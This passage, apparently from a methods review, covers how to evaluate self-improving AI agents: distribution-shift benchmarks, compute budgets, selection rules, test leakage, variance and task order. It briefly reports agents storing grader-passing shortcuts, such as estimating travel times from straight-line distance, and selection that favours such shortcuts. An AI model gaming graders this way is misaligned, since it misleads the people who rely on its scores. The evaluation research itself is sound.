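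The methods ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness all repaired some failures, but performance on unseen tasks rarely improved for long and sometimes fell. Extending the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks didn't change this. With SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B repaired more ALFWorld tasks than Qwen3.5-4B, but the larger model's score on unseen tasks fell.

Some of the repairs may be luck, since an agent that solves a task one time in five has a 51% chance of failing it three times in a row. To measure repair fairly, researchers therefore also need to retry the failed tasks without the update. In a follow-up experiment, Zhao and colleagues did compare agents with and without experience on the same failed tasks.

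That experiment also tested whether faulty lessons were to blame. Zhao and colleagues inspected the updates by hand and found that the agent had identified the wrong cause in between 25% and 53% of them, depending on the model, method and benchmark. Other updates left out an important condition. For example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". They then kept only the lessons they had verified as correct. Repairs increased in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark, but in four of them the agent still did no better on unseen tasks than with no experience, because the correct lessons were too specific to the tasks they came from.

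These results apply to agents that learn only from failures. With Qwen3.5-27B, learning from successful attempts produced larger gains on unseen tasks. But those attempts came from tasks the model had solved three times in a row, so the learning tasks were also easier.

### When the website changes

An agent's environment can also change while its task stays the same. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) has web agents learn skills on one version of a site and then use them under altered conditions. Its 355 tasks are on GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which cover software projects, online shops and publishing. The goal, objects involved, available functions and success criteria stay the same in every condition.

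The updated site uses a different version or theme. Two further tests run on both the original and the updated site. One changes the layout and page structure, and the other adds pop-ups that block the agent's clicks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Original site | Original, new layout | Original, pop-ups | Updated site | Updated, new layout | Updated, pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
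| ASI | 53.7 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| AWM | 50.1 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |

ASI's agent rarely used its learned skills, so their failure probably explains only part of the 38-point drop. The agent made 0.18 skill calls per task on the original site and 0.05 on the updated site with pop-ups. Skills could therefore have helped on at most 18% of the original tasks and done harm on at most 5% of the altered ones. Unless merely listing the skills in the prompt affects the agent, they account for at most 23 of the 38 points, and at least 15 must come from the site being harder to use with or without skills. Running the same agent without skills in all six conditions would separate the effect of the skills from that of the harder site.

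Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss by keeping ASI's skills fixed and adding a step that checks which actions the current page allows. This raised the average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%. Because the skills stay frozen after learning on the original site, these tests measure whether what the agent learned still works after the site changes, not how quickly a method would learn the new site.

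### When developers add tools and skills

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies changes made to the harness by its developers rather than by the evolution method. The benchmark has 17 streams and 802 tasks, and each stream adds tools, skills or specialist agents in three to six stages. Common tools are added before rare ones. Each task first appears at the stage where everything it needs is available, then returns at later stages, when the agent has more options to choose from. Nothing is removed, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a tool disappears.

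Ke and colleagues ran the streams in two modes. In deployment mode, a fresh agent starts each stage with no experience from earlier ones. It has nothing to forget, so if it does worse on old tasks, the cause must be the larger harness or chance. Relative to earlier performance, the largest falls were 5.3% after adding tools, 4.0% after adding skills and 34.7% after adding specialist agents. The 34.7% fall comes from a set of 63 tasks, of which the agent passes only about 4%, so a handful of tasks may account for it.

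In self-evolving mode, the agent carries its memory, prompt or code from stage to stage. The table shows the method that did best on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of business tasks, and how the same method did on Agents' Last Exam, which covers a wider range of work. The numbers are pass rates in percent.

| What developers add | Best method on business tasks | Business tasks, no learning | Business tasks, learning | Last Exam, no learning | Last Exam, learning |
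|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | MemToolAgent | 30.2 | 38.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Skills | GEPA | 18.9 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Specialist agents | Meta-Harness | 8.8 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

None of the three winners improved on Agents' Last Exam, although the differences there are only one or two tasks. Picking the best of several methods makes the gains on the business tasks look somewhat larger than they are.

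Retaining old skills and learning new tasks can also conflict. When the developers added tools on Agents' Last Exam, GEPA improved on earlier tasks but did a relative 28.5% worse on newly introduced ones. Ke and colleagues call performance on the new tasks "forward transfer", although the agent has by then learned from other tasks in the same stage. When comparing studies, it helps to know whether forward transfer was measured before or after such learning.

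### What to hold fixed

Suppose an evolving agent's score on old tasks falls from 60 to 50 after developers add more tools. As with a changed protocol, the fall counts against learning only if it is larger than that of an unchanging agent tested at the same two points. If E₁ and E₂ are the evolving agent's scores and C₁ and C₂ the unchanging agent's, the change due to learning is

(E₂ − E₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

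If the unchanging agent falls from 40 to 32, the result is −10 − (−8) = −2, so most of the apparent forgetting comes from the tools. The unchanging agent should also receive the new tools but otherwise keep its original prompt, memory and code.

The comparison also depends on several other conditions:

- Switch off updates during every test, and test a copy of the agent. Otherwise the test tasks become learning tasks, and later checkpoints have an unfair advantage.
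- Use the same held-out tasks at each checkpoint. If a later stage brings new tasks, report them separately from the old ones.
- Give every method the same stream in the same order, since earlier tasks can help or harm later learning, as *PATH-Bench* measures. Zhao and colleagues built a separate stream for each model, so their scores can't rank the models.
- Keep the model version, grader and test limits the same throughout.
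- Reset files and other leftovers before each test, unless the agent would keep them in deployment. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) separates the effects of corrections within a task, work left over from earlier tasks, and learned updates.

A checkpoint saved just before each planned change is also useful, because without it nobody can tell whether an agent lost a skill after the change or had never learned it.

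## Putting the methods on equal terms

A comparison between two methods can be unfair even when both are tested on the same tasks with the same changes. If one method uses a stronger model to write its updates, has access to the correct answers, or makes twice as many attempts, its higher score may come from those advantages rather than from a better way of learning.

The model that writes the updates can matter more than anything else. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) had five models improve the same starting harnesses on four benchmarks. Each model worked through two coding agents, one shared by all five and one made by its own developer. Changing the model moved the gain by 14.2% of the headroom on average, and changing the coding agent moved it by 7.9%. With the shared coding agent on OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 closed 63% of the headroom and GPT-5.6 Terra closed 14%. If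 one evolution method used Opus 5 and another used Terra, comparing their results would mostly measure the difference between the two models.

The table lists the conditions to make equal, or at least to report.

| Condition | How an inequality can produce a false winner | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | one agent's model has a fault that is easy to fix | use the same model and reasoning settings |
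| Starting harness | one method gets credit for repairing a poor harness, as two settings alone were worth 25 points on ARC-AGI-3 | start from the same harness and report its score |
| Model that writes the updates | a strong writer puts its own solution into the harness | use the same model for every method |
| Feedback | in GDPevo, GPT-5.5 gained 15.1 points from correct answers but 8.4 from scores | show every method the same scores, traces and answers |
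| Tools and outside information | one method downloads a harness that someone else tuned to the benchmark | allow or block the same sources, and log access |
| Rollouts | more attempts give more chances to find an improvement, and more lucky scores | count selection, rejected updates and restarts |
| Tokens | one method's attempts are much longer | count the tokens of the agent and of the writer |
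| Money | equal numbers of tokens cost different amounts | publish the prices and the total cost |
| Time | under a deadline, one method runs more attempts in parallel | use the same machines and limits on parallel runs |

Some methods depend on a particular coding agent or kind of feedback, so identical conditions can put them at a disadvantage. The organisers can run each method twice, once under the shared conditions and once under its own. In the experiments by Ursekar and colleagues, the shared coding agent did better than the model developer's own agent in 11 of 20 pairings of model and benchmark, and worse in the other 9. But on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, both GPT models did much better with OpenAI's Codex, which tests with only the shared agent would not have shown.

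### Equal rollouts, unequal tokens

Suppose two methods improve the same agent with 200 rollouts each. Method A's updates make the agent check its work at length, while method B's keep the attempts short. These numbers are invented:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens per rollout | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens for all rollouts | 12 million | 4 million |
| Tokens for writing updates | 1 million | 2 million |
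| Total tokens | 13 million | 6 million |
| Gain on the test tasks | 10 points | 8 points |

Method A wins by 2 points when both methods get 200 rollouts. But A uses 65,000 tokens per rollout, while B uses 30,000, including the writing. B could therefore have made about 433 rollouts with A's 13 million tokens, and A could have made only about 92 with B's 6 million.

To compare the methods at 6 million tokens, the organisers need the harness that A would have submitted at that point. If that harness gained 5 points, B wins at 6 million. To compare them at 13 million tokens, the organisers have to let B continue, because its gain might keep rising or have levelled off. Since the winner can depend on the budget, it helps to have every method submit a harness at two or three token totals fixed in advance.

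The finished harnesses also differ in cost. If attempts are as long in use as they were during learning, A's agent costs three times as much per task as B's. B's agent could therefore make three attempts for the same price, and *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found on three benchmarks that an optimised harness's lead shrinks as both agents get more attempts. *HARBOR* (2026) therefore caps the finished agent's cost per task. *HarnessPro* (2026) returns several harnesses at different costs, so for a fair comparison, each one should be matched with rivals that cost about the same.

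Such differences are common. HarnessOpt-Bench gives every participant four full passes through the learning tasks and four through the selection tasks. Under this allowance, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 49% of the headroom on OfficeQA through Codex and 29% through the shared coding agent. The agent being improved used 2.00 million tokens with Codex and 1.17 million with the shared coding agent, so the two gains were not measured at equal token use.

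More tokens don't always bring a larger gain, however. Claude Opus 5 gained 59% with an average of 9.97 million tokens through its own coding agent, and 63% with an average of 3.77 million through the shared one. The higher average is due to one run that used 16.89 million tokens, while the other used 3.05 million.

A limit only matters if the methods come close to reaching it. HarnessOpt-Bench limits both evaluation calls and task attempts, but the median participant used 4% of its calls and 82% of its attempts. The benchmark records the writing model's tokens but does not limit them, so participants can reason for as long as they like. This makes sense for measuring what a model can achieve when reasoning is not scarce, but in a comparison of methods it would favour one that uses a great deal of reasoning for a small gain.

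Each method should be free to divide its total budget in its own way. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes a choice between analysing failures, evaluating candidate harnesses and running more rounds, and reports that the quality of the analysis was the bottleneck. It also favours several independent searches over a single long one. If a method searches five times and submits the best result, all five searches count towards its budget. Limiting only the number of refinement attempts, as *HarnessFlow* (2026) does, does not control the resources used in each attempt.

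### Reporting gains on old and new tasks

Even with equal budgets, the reported gain depends on which tasks and which version of the harness researchers use to measure it. *HarnessX* (2026) reports an average gain of 14.5 points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It measures every gain on the tasks used for evolution and states that it did not test the harnesses on unseen tasks.

The reported scores are also the highest that each harness reached during up to 15 rounds. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 started at 73.8%, never exceeded that score and ended at 49.5%, but the main results list its gain as zero. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had gained 18.2 points after three rounds, but its gain had fallen to 5.4 points by the fifth. To get the peak score rather than the final one, a user would have to reliably identify the best round instead of keeping the latest version.

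Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the updates for all the agents, including those running the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which gained 44.0 points on ALFWorld. Some of this gain may come from Opus's skill, stored in the harness. An extreme case is the Meta-Harness program that solved ALFWorld tasks without calling the agent's model.

*HarnessX* includes one comparison on nearly equal terms, between its four-stage procedure and a single coding agent. Both used Opus 4.6, with the same infrastructure and number of rounds. On 103 tasks, the four-stage procedure scored 87.4% and the single agent scored 86.4%, a difference of one task. The four-stage procedure's advantage was that it used about 12% fewer tokens, not that it was more accurate.

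In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested them on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, filters out edits that mention particular tasks, asks the agent where the harness got in its way, and improves code and written guidance separately before merging them. It started from the same minimal harness as the rival method, AHE, and GPT-5.4 filled every role.

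| Harness | 50 evolution tasks | 450 test tasks | Gain on evolution tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 | – | – |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 | +9.0 | +3.1 |
| HarnessCompass, filter only | 62.0 | 58.4 | +8.0 | +6.8 |
| HarnessCompass, filter and agent's reports | 66.0 | 55.8 | +12.0 | +4.2 |
| HarnessCompass, complete | 66.0 | 60.4 | +12.0 | +8.8 |

If Zhang and colleagues had reported only the evolution tasks, as *HarnessX* does, AHE would have ranked above the version with only the filter. On the test tasks, AHE scores 3.7 points lower than that version. The last two versions tie at 66.0 on the evolution tasks but differ by 4.6 points on the test tasks.

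The test tasks are new but similar to the evolution tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew the 50 evolution tasks at random, so both sets come from the same benchmark and largely the same code repositories. The test therefore supports a claim only about new tasks of the same kind.

The claim that HarnessCompass is more efficient than AHE needs a correction for the work done in each round. HarnessCompass took 5 rounds and AHE took 20, but HarnessCompass runs its tasks three times per round: once with the current harness, once with the new code and once with the new guidance. If AHE runs its tasks once per round, HarnessCompass ran each task 15 times and AHE 20 times. HarnessCompass also makes four extra model calls for each failed task.

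### Choosing the final update without the shifted test

The tie at 66.0 raises a practical problem because a method has to submit one harness, and the tasks available for choosing it may not show which candidate will do best under new conditions. Choosing by the score on the shifted test would solve this, but it would turn the test into a selection set.

Image recognition research had the same problem years earlier. In domain generalisation, an algorithm learns from several kinds of images, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on another kind, such as sketches. Many papers reported algorithms that beat ordinary training, but the papers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the final model.

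*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and used it to compare ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training images, with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. Each algorithm got 20 random choices of settings, and the same three selection rules applied to all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

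| How to choose the final model | What the rule assumes | Ordinary training | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out images from the training domains | the test resembles the training data | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave out each training domain in turn and score on it | the test domain is another draw from the same family | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Score on held-out images from the test domain | researchers have access to the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

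Under equal conditions, no algorithm beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, but this is weaker evidence because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work, and they accept that it might also improve some of the older algorithms.

Choosing settings differently for each method can easily make one look better than another. In the Colored MNIST dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit helps predict its label, but the relation changes between domains. The IRM algorithm scored 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on the training domains and 70.2% when they chose them on the test domain. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5%, respectively. Tuning IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains would therefore give IRM a lead of 18.2 points.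 The lead is 11.7 points when both are tuned on the test domain, and it disappears when both are tuned on the training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its final model is incomplete. They allow choosing the model on the test domain only if access to that domain is limited and the result is clearly labelled and reported as an extra.

Later work supports the warning but has not settled how to choose models. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that models with high scores on the training domains often did badly on the test domain, and attributed this to misleading correlations in the selection data. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) still reports results for models selected on the test domain, which it describes as common practice. It also argues that 20 trials are too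 few for algorithms with many settings, so an equal budget can favour simple methods.

The datasets were a limitation too. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a later benchmark, NICO++, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. Selection remains an open problem, and *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares selection rules over 540 training runs. Its researchers developed part of their rule on one dataset and fixed that part before testing on two others. They did not fix the rest in advance, and they label the comparisons that depend on it exploratory.

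For self-improving agents, the organisers can choose between two selection rules that don't use the test shift:

- Use new tasks from the learning benchmarks. This is cheap and sufficient when the test differs little from them. In DomainBed it worked better than leaving out whole domains, although Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which ordinary training did better.
- Leave out one learning benchmark at a time. With four benchmarks, a method evolves four harnesses, each on three benchmarks, and scores each on the fourth. The organisers keep the settings with the best average, such as the number of rounds or the limit on harness length, and evolve the final harness on all four. This takes five runs for one group of settings and four more for each alternative.

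The distribution shift used to select a method's settings should differ from the one in the final test. In SelfImprove-Bench, for example, participants could choose settings by how well learning transfers between the two planning games, while the final test uses the exploration games. Participants should state each method's selection rule in advance and submit one harness per run for testing. The HarnessOpt-Bench server enforces this order by running the test tasks only after a participant has nominated a harness.

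### How a reused test set leaks

A test set can influence later choices even if no agent ever sees its tasks. Suppose a research group tries 20 versions of a method, measures each on the same test set and publishes the best. Assume that all 20 are equally good and solve each of 100 tasks with a probability of 50%, independently of one another. A single score then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

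or 5 points. The best of 20 such scores lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is 9.3 points.

| Equally good versions tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 59.3 |
| 100 | 62.5 |

The effect is smaller when many tasks always come out the same way. If only 40 of the 100 tasks depend on luck, the best of 20 versions scores about 5.9 points too high, which is still more than the difference between many published methods.

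This calculation assumes that the group prepared all its versions in advance. Usually the group builds each new version from the one that scored best, so the new version keeps whatever happened to suit those 100 tasks. The group may also drop ideas that failed on those tasks by chance. The same thing happens between groups when many publish scores on one public test set and copy the apparent winner.

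The selection scores in HarnessOpt-Bench were too high, as they were on Terminal-Bench. Most submitted harnesses scored lower on the test tasks than the best selection score during the search. Ursekar and colleagues point out that the selection and test tasks may also differ in difficulty.

Statisticians have proposed several remedies. One is to add random noise to every reported score, so that a small difference between scores gives little information about the individual tasks. Another is a leaderboard rule called the Ladder, which releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best.

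### REUSE and what its guarantee requires

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a stricter remedy for evolution methods. Their procedure, REUSE, lets a method use the same selection tasks in every round but tells it almost nothing about the results:

1. The proposer writes up to K candidates, using separate learning tasks that it can study freely.
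2. REUSE compares each candidate with the current agent on the selection tasks. It counts only the tasks that one of them passes and the other fails.
3. For each candidate, it calculates how likely at least that many wins would be if every such task were a coin toss.
4. If this probability is below a threshold for any candidate, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain among those that pass. The proposer learns only which candidate won, or that none did.

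In round t, after p earlier promotions, each candidate gets an error allowance of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

Here α is the accepted chance of any error in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to distribute p promotions over the earlier rounds. The proposer sees only the decisions, so the selection tasks can influence its next candidates only through the history of those decisions. The formula divides α among all possible histories. REUSE uses part of δ for the test and the rest to estimate a lower limit on the improvement.

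The threshold quickly becomes demanding. With α = 0.05, eight candidates per round and an even split of δ, a candidate needs at least 11 wins and no losses in the first round. In the tenth round, after two promotions, it needs 30 wins and no losses. Zeng and colleagues' split of Terminal-Bench had only 18 selection tasks, so no candidate could pass in the tenth round. Screening the candidates on the learning tasks and submitting only one per round lowers the first-round requirement to eight wins.

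Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a much larger set of examples. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. The researchers repeated every run with 30 random seeds and measured the true improvement on 50,000 examples that no method had access to. A promotion is false if it did not improve accuracy on these examples. The table shows some of the results, with improvements in percentage points.

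| Procedure | Improvement, 2,000 selection examples | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Improvement, 10,000 selection examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring candidate | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 |
| Divide the allowance equally among all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE made individual promotions more trustworthy but didn't produce a better final program. When the procedure simply kept the best-scoring candidate, about one in five promotions was false, but the selection score overstated the final program's improvement by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples. Dividing the allowance equally also avoided false promotions, even though this method doesn't account for candidates that depend on earlier results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much that dependence matters in practice. Sun and colleagues note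 that studies of reused benchmarks have often found less overfitting than the theory allows.

The guarantee requires that the selection tasks are drawn independently at random from the population of interest and were not used to develop the starting agent or the learning data. A public benchmark doesn't meet this condition if its users have tuned their harnesses on it for months. The proposer must also receive only the promotion decisions from the selection tasks, whereas most evolution methods give it scores and many give it traces. These methods can still give it traces from the learning tasks.

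Above all, the guarantee that promoted updates improve the average score applies only to the population that the selection tasks came from, not to a shifted test. With the flawed SpreadsheetBench grader, the rule to write values does raise that average, so REUSE would promote it given enough tasks. The update could then lower the score wherever the grader checks formulas properly.

The organisers should therefore keep the shifted test out of every run, use it once per submitted harness and publish how many versions of each method they have tested on it. Anyone who revises a method after seeing the result needs new test tasks for the next measurement. A benchmark that generates its tasks by program can easily produce more, but the organisers of a fixed benchmark have to set some aside at the start.

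## How many runs and tasks a ranking needs

Running the same evolution method twice with the same model, tasks and budget will usually produce two different updates with different scores. A score difference between two methods is only informative if it is larger than this variation. The organisers therefore need to know how much scores vary by chance and what causes the variation, because each cause needs a different remedy.

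### Three sources of chance

Suppose a method runs three times, and the organisers test each finished update twice on the same tasks. These scores are invented:

| Run | First test | Second test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| 2 | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| 3 | 57 | 61 | 59 |

The two tests of each update differ by 4 points because the agent passes some tasks on one attempt and fails them on another. The variance of this evaluation noise is σ². The averages differ by up to 9 points, mostly because the runs produced updates of different quality. The variance of that quality between runs is τ². For one run tested once, Zeng and colleagues split the variance of the score into these two parts:

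Var(score) = σ² + τ².

In the example, the variance within each run is σ² = 8. The three averages have a variance of 21, but this includes half of σ² because each average comes from two tests. Subtracting 4 leaves τ² = 17. A single score therefore has a standard deviation of √(8 + 17) = 5 points.

The third source is the choice of test tasks. Its effect can't be estimated from the table because every test used the same tasks. The method might have looked better or worse on another equally suitable set. Zeng and colleagues include this variation in their formal definition of σ², but their estimates exclude it because they come from repeated tests on fixed tasks. The learning tasks were fixed too, so τ² doesn't measure how much the updates would vary with other learning tasks.

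A ranking of methods must account for both variances, because the next person to use a method will get a different update from the ones tested. Someone deciding whether to install one finished update can ignore the run-to-run variance, τ², because no new run will take place.

### Runs needed to detect a difference

Zeng and colleagues measured both variances in 1,030 evolution runs, covering seven methods and six models, though not every combination. They ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark and tested each update 8 or 16 times. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods, each method needs

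N ≥ 2 · ((z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β}) / Δ)² · (τ² + σ²)

independent runs, each tested once. Here α is the accepted chance of reporting a difference between equally good methods, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a true difference. With α = 5% and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The factor of 2 is there because both methods' scores vary.

On Terminal-Bench, the typical combined standard deviation is 4.1 points. For a difference of 3.4 points, the calculation is

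2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8,

so each method needs about 23 runs. Halving the difference would quadruple the number.

The 3.4 points are the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor, across 171 results in a survey of nine papers on agent evolution. The middle half of the leads lay between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results had an error bar, and only six averaged several evolution runs. In 15 cases, beating the strongest competitor proved little because that competitor did no better than the starting agent.

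The table shows how many runs such leads require. The last two columns come from a simulation by Zeng and colleagues. They drew one run and one test for each of four text-based methods and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all runs.

| Benchmark | Runs for 1.2 points | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Single runs pick the best method | Single runs get the full order right |
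|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% | 29% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% | 8% |
| Random guess | – | – | – | 25% | 4% |

On Terminal-Bench, choosing the best method from one run each is barely better than guessing. ALFWorld is almost as noisy, but the methods differ more there, so one run per method is enough to identify the best one 73% of the time. The number of runs needed therefore depends as much on the expected difference between methods as on the benchmark.

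These numbers are medians, and some methods are much less stable. GEPA with GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench has τ = 6.0 and σ = 3.6. If both methods in a comparison varied that much, each would need about 67 runs to detect 3.4 points. The formula also underestimates the number of runs needed when N is very small, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the variance.

Scores on other benchmarks can vary much less between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools on images, reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models over three complete runs each. These agents were not evolving, so the figures do not include τ². A language model grades the benchmark, and regrading the same rollouts changed the scores almost as much as repeating the full run. With such a grader, it is worth checking whether grading each rollout several times removes much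 of the noise, since this is cheaper than generating new rollouts.

### Selecting updates inside a run

Noise also affects which updates a method keeps while it runs. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 100 candidate skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave the selector one rollout of each skill on each task and used the remaining rollouts, at least seven, to estimate the skill's true quality. Choosing between two skills by their observed results identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The selection rules of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two rollouts, identified it 48.6% of the time. Language-model judges given the whole trace did no better.

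This is a harsh test, because the selectors apparently compared skills on one task at a time. If two skills solve a task with probabilities p and q, and a coin toss decides ties, one rollout of each identifies the better skill with probability

1/2 + (p − q)/2.

Even a 10-point difference gives only 55%. A real selector adds up the results of many tasks, which helps, but not enough when the selection set is small.

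A rough calculation shows how much it helps. On the 53 test tasks of Terminal-Bench, σ is about 3.8 points. On the 18 selection tasks, it should be about 3.8 × √(53/18) = 6.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The table shows the chance that a changed harness outscores the current one, assuming normally distributed noise.

| True effect of the change | One rollout per task | 16 rollouts per task |
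|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 37% | 10% |
| +3 points | 63% | 90% |
| +10 points | 86% | over 99% |
| +30 points | over 99% | over 99% |

If an agent tested ten small improvements and ten equally small mistakes with one rollout per task, about six of the improvements and four of the mistakes would be kept in the harness. A shortcut worth 30 points would be kept almost every time, so noisy selection favours large shortcuts over small real improvements.

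Mistakes then accumulate. *PACE* (2026) says that the usual rule of keeping whatever scores higher amounts to a long series of tests on the same few tasks, and that a larger selection set only postpones the problem if the run continues. In the runs that Zeng and colleagues re-tested, all copies of a method started from the same text, but by the last round their true quality had a standard deviation of 2.0 to 4.9 points, depending on the method and model. Noisy selection therefore causes part of τ².

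Using more rollouts for selection can improve the final score. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave SkillOpt-Lite 16 rollouts per selection task instead of one, which raised the average final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%. With a single rollout, an ordinary update sometimes got a lucky score of about 80%, and later updates couldn't beat it, so the run stalled within four rounds. But the 16-rollout version had 16 times the selection budget, so the experiment doesn't show that extra selection rollouts are the best use of a fixed budget.

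Better selection also requires good candidates. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best one solved 57.5% of attempts at new tasks, compared with an average of 49.2%. Luck could explain this lead, because each score comes from 160 rollouts, and the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could lead by up to about 10 points on average. A second analysis corrects for this luck. Choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%, compared with 58.4% for simulated pools of equally good skills. So the proposer wrote some useful skills, but the detectable benefit was about 3 points and required choosing the right skill for each task.

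Zeng and colleagues suggest adding cheaper measurements of behaviour, such as how often the agent can see why a check failed. The variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass/fail result. A small variance is useful only if the measure also predicts success, and they warn that an agent can score better on such measures without solving more tasks.

### Repeated runs and the order of tasks

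A single run also doesn't test how task order affects methods that learn as tasks arrive. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, using ReasoningBank and AWM, which stores workflows from successful attempts. A GPT-5-mini agent worked through web tasks one by one, and its score was the share it solved along the way. The researchers ran each method three times in the benchmark's default order and three times in each of two shuffled orders. The table shows the average scores on WebArena's 812 tasks.

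| Order | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| First shuffle | – | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| Second shuffle | – | 49.8 | 50.7 |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default order but lost about 4.5 points on average in the shuffled ones. It ranked above AWM in every order, but whether either method is worth using depends on the order.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden curriculum. In two of the three task sequences they plot, the agent without memory solves about 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% after task 150. The default order therefore lets a method collect lessons from easy successes first. Shuffling may also separate similar tasks that were adjacent, so the experiment doesn't prove that difficulty is the cause. A shuffle that keeps easy tasks before hard ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

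The effect of task order also varies between benchmarks. On VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, ReasoningBank scored 55.6 in the default order and 56.0 and 56.4 in two shuffled orders, all above the 54.9 without memory. On WebArena with Gemini-2.5-Pro, its score fell from 51.0 to 48.0 after one shuffle, below the 49.0 without memory.

Chance events early in a run can have lasting effects. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated travel times from the straight-line distance. If the estimate passed, this trick entered the memory. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the trick later. Ye and colleagues think such lessons make runs diverge. They also found that memories often contained advice the agent couldn't follow, such as to call an API. Adding the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions when writing memories raised the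 first shuffled score from 49.8 to 52.7, still below the score without memory.

The evidence that memory increases variance is mixed. With GPT-5-mini, the standard deviation was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. But both methods share the same baseline runs, so one unusually stable baseline makes both look more variable. In another check, of ReasoningBank on WebArena, the standard deviation rose in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, because the 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

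Three more runs in the default order, making six in total, left the gain from ReasoningBank at 1.4 points and lowered the p-value from 0.23 to 0.07, so even six runs weren't enough to establish a gain of this size. The gap between the best and worst runs mostly widened, as expected, since it is on average about 50% larger with six runs than with three. The standard deviation is therefore a better measure of spread when studies use different numbers of runs.

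### What more rollouts cannot fix

The held-out Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, which found no average gain from harness evolution, used 34 test tasks and had a success rate of 63.2%. Suppose that each task is all or nothing, so the agent either always solves it or never does. Repeating the test then gives exactly the same score every time, but another 34 tasks drawn from the same source would give a different one. The standard error from the choice of tasks is

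√(0.632 × 0.368 / 34) = 0.083,

or about 8 points. Now suppose instead that the agent has a 63.2% chance of solving every task. The standard error with one rollout per task is again 8 points, but all of it comes from the rollouts, and ten rollouts per task reduce it to 2.6. Real benchmarks lie between these extremes, so 8 points is the most that the choice of tasks can contribute.

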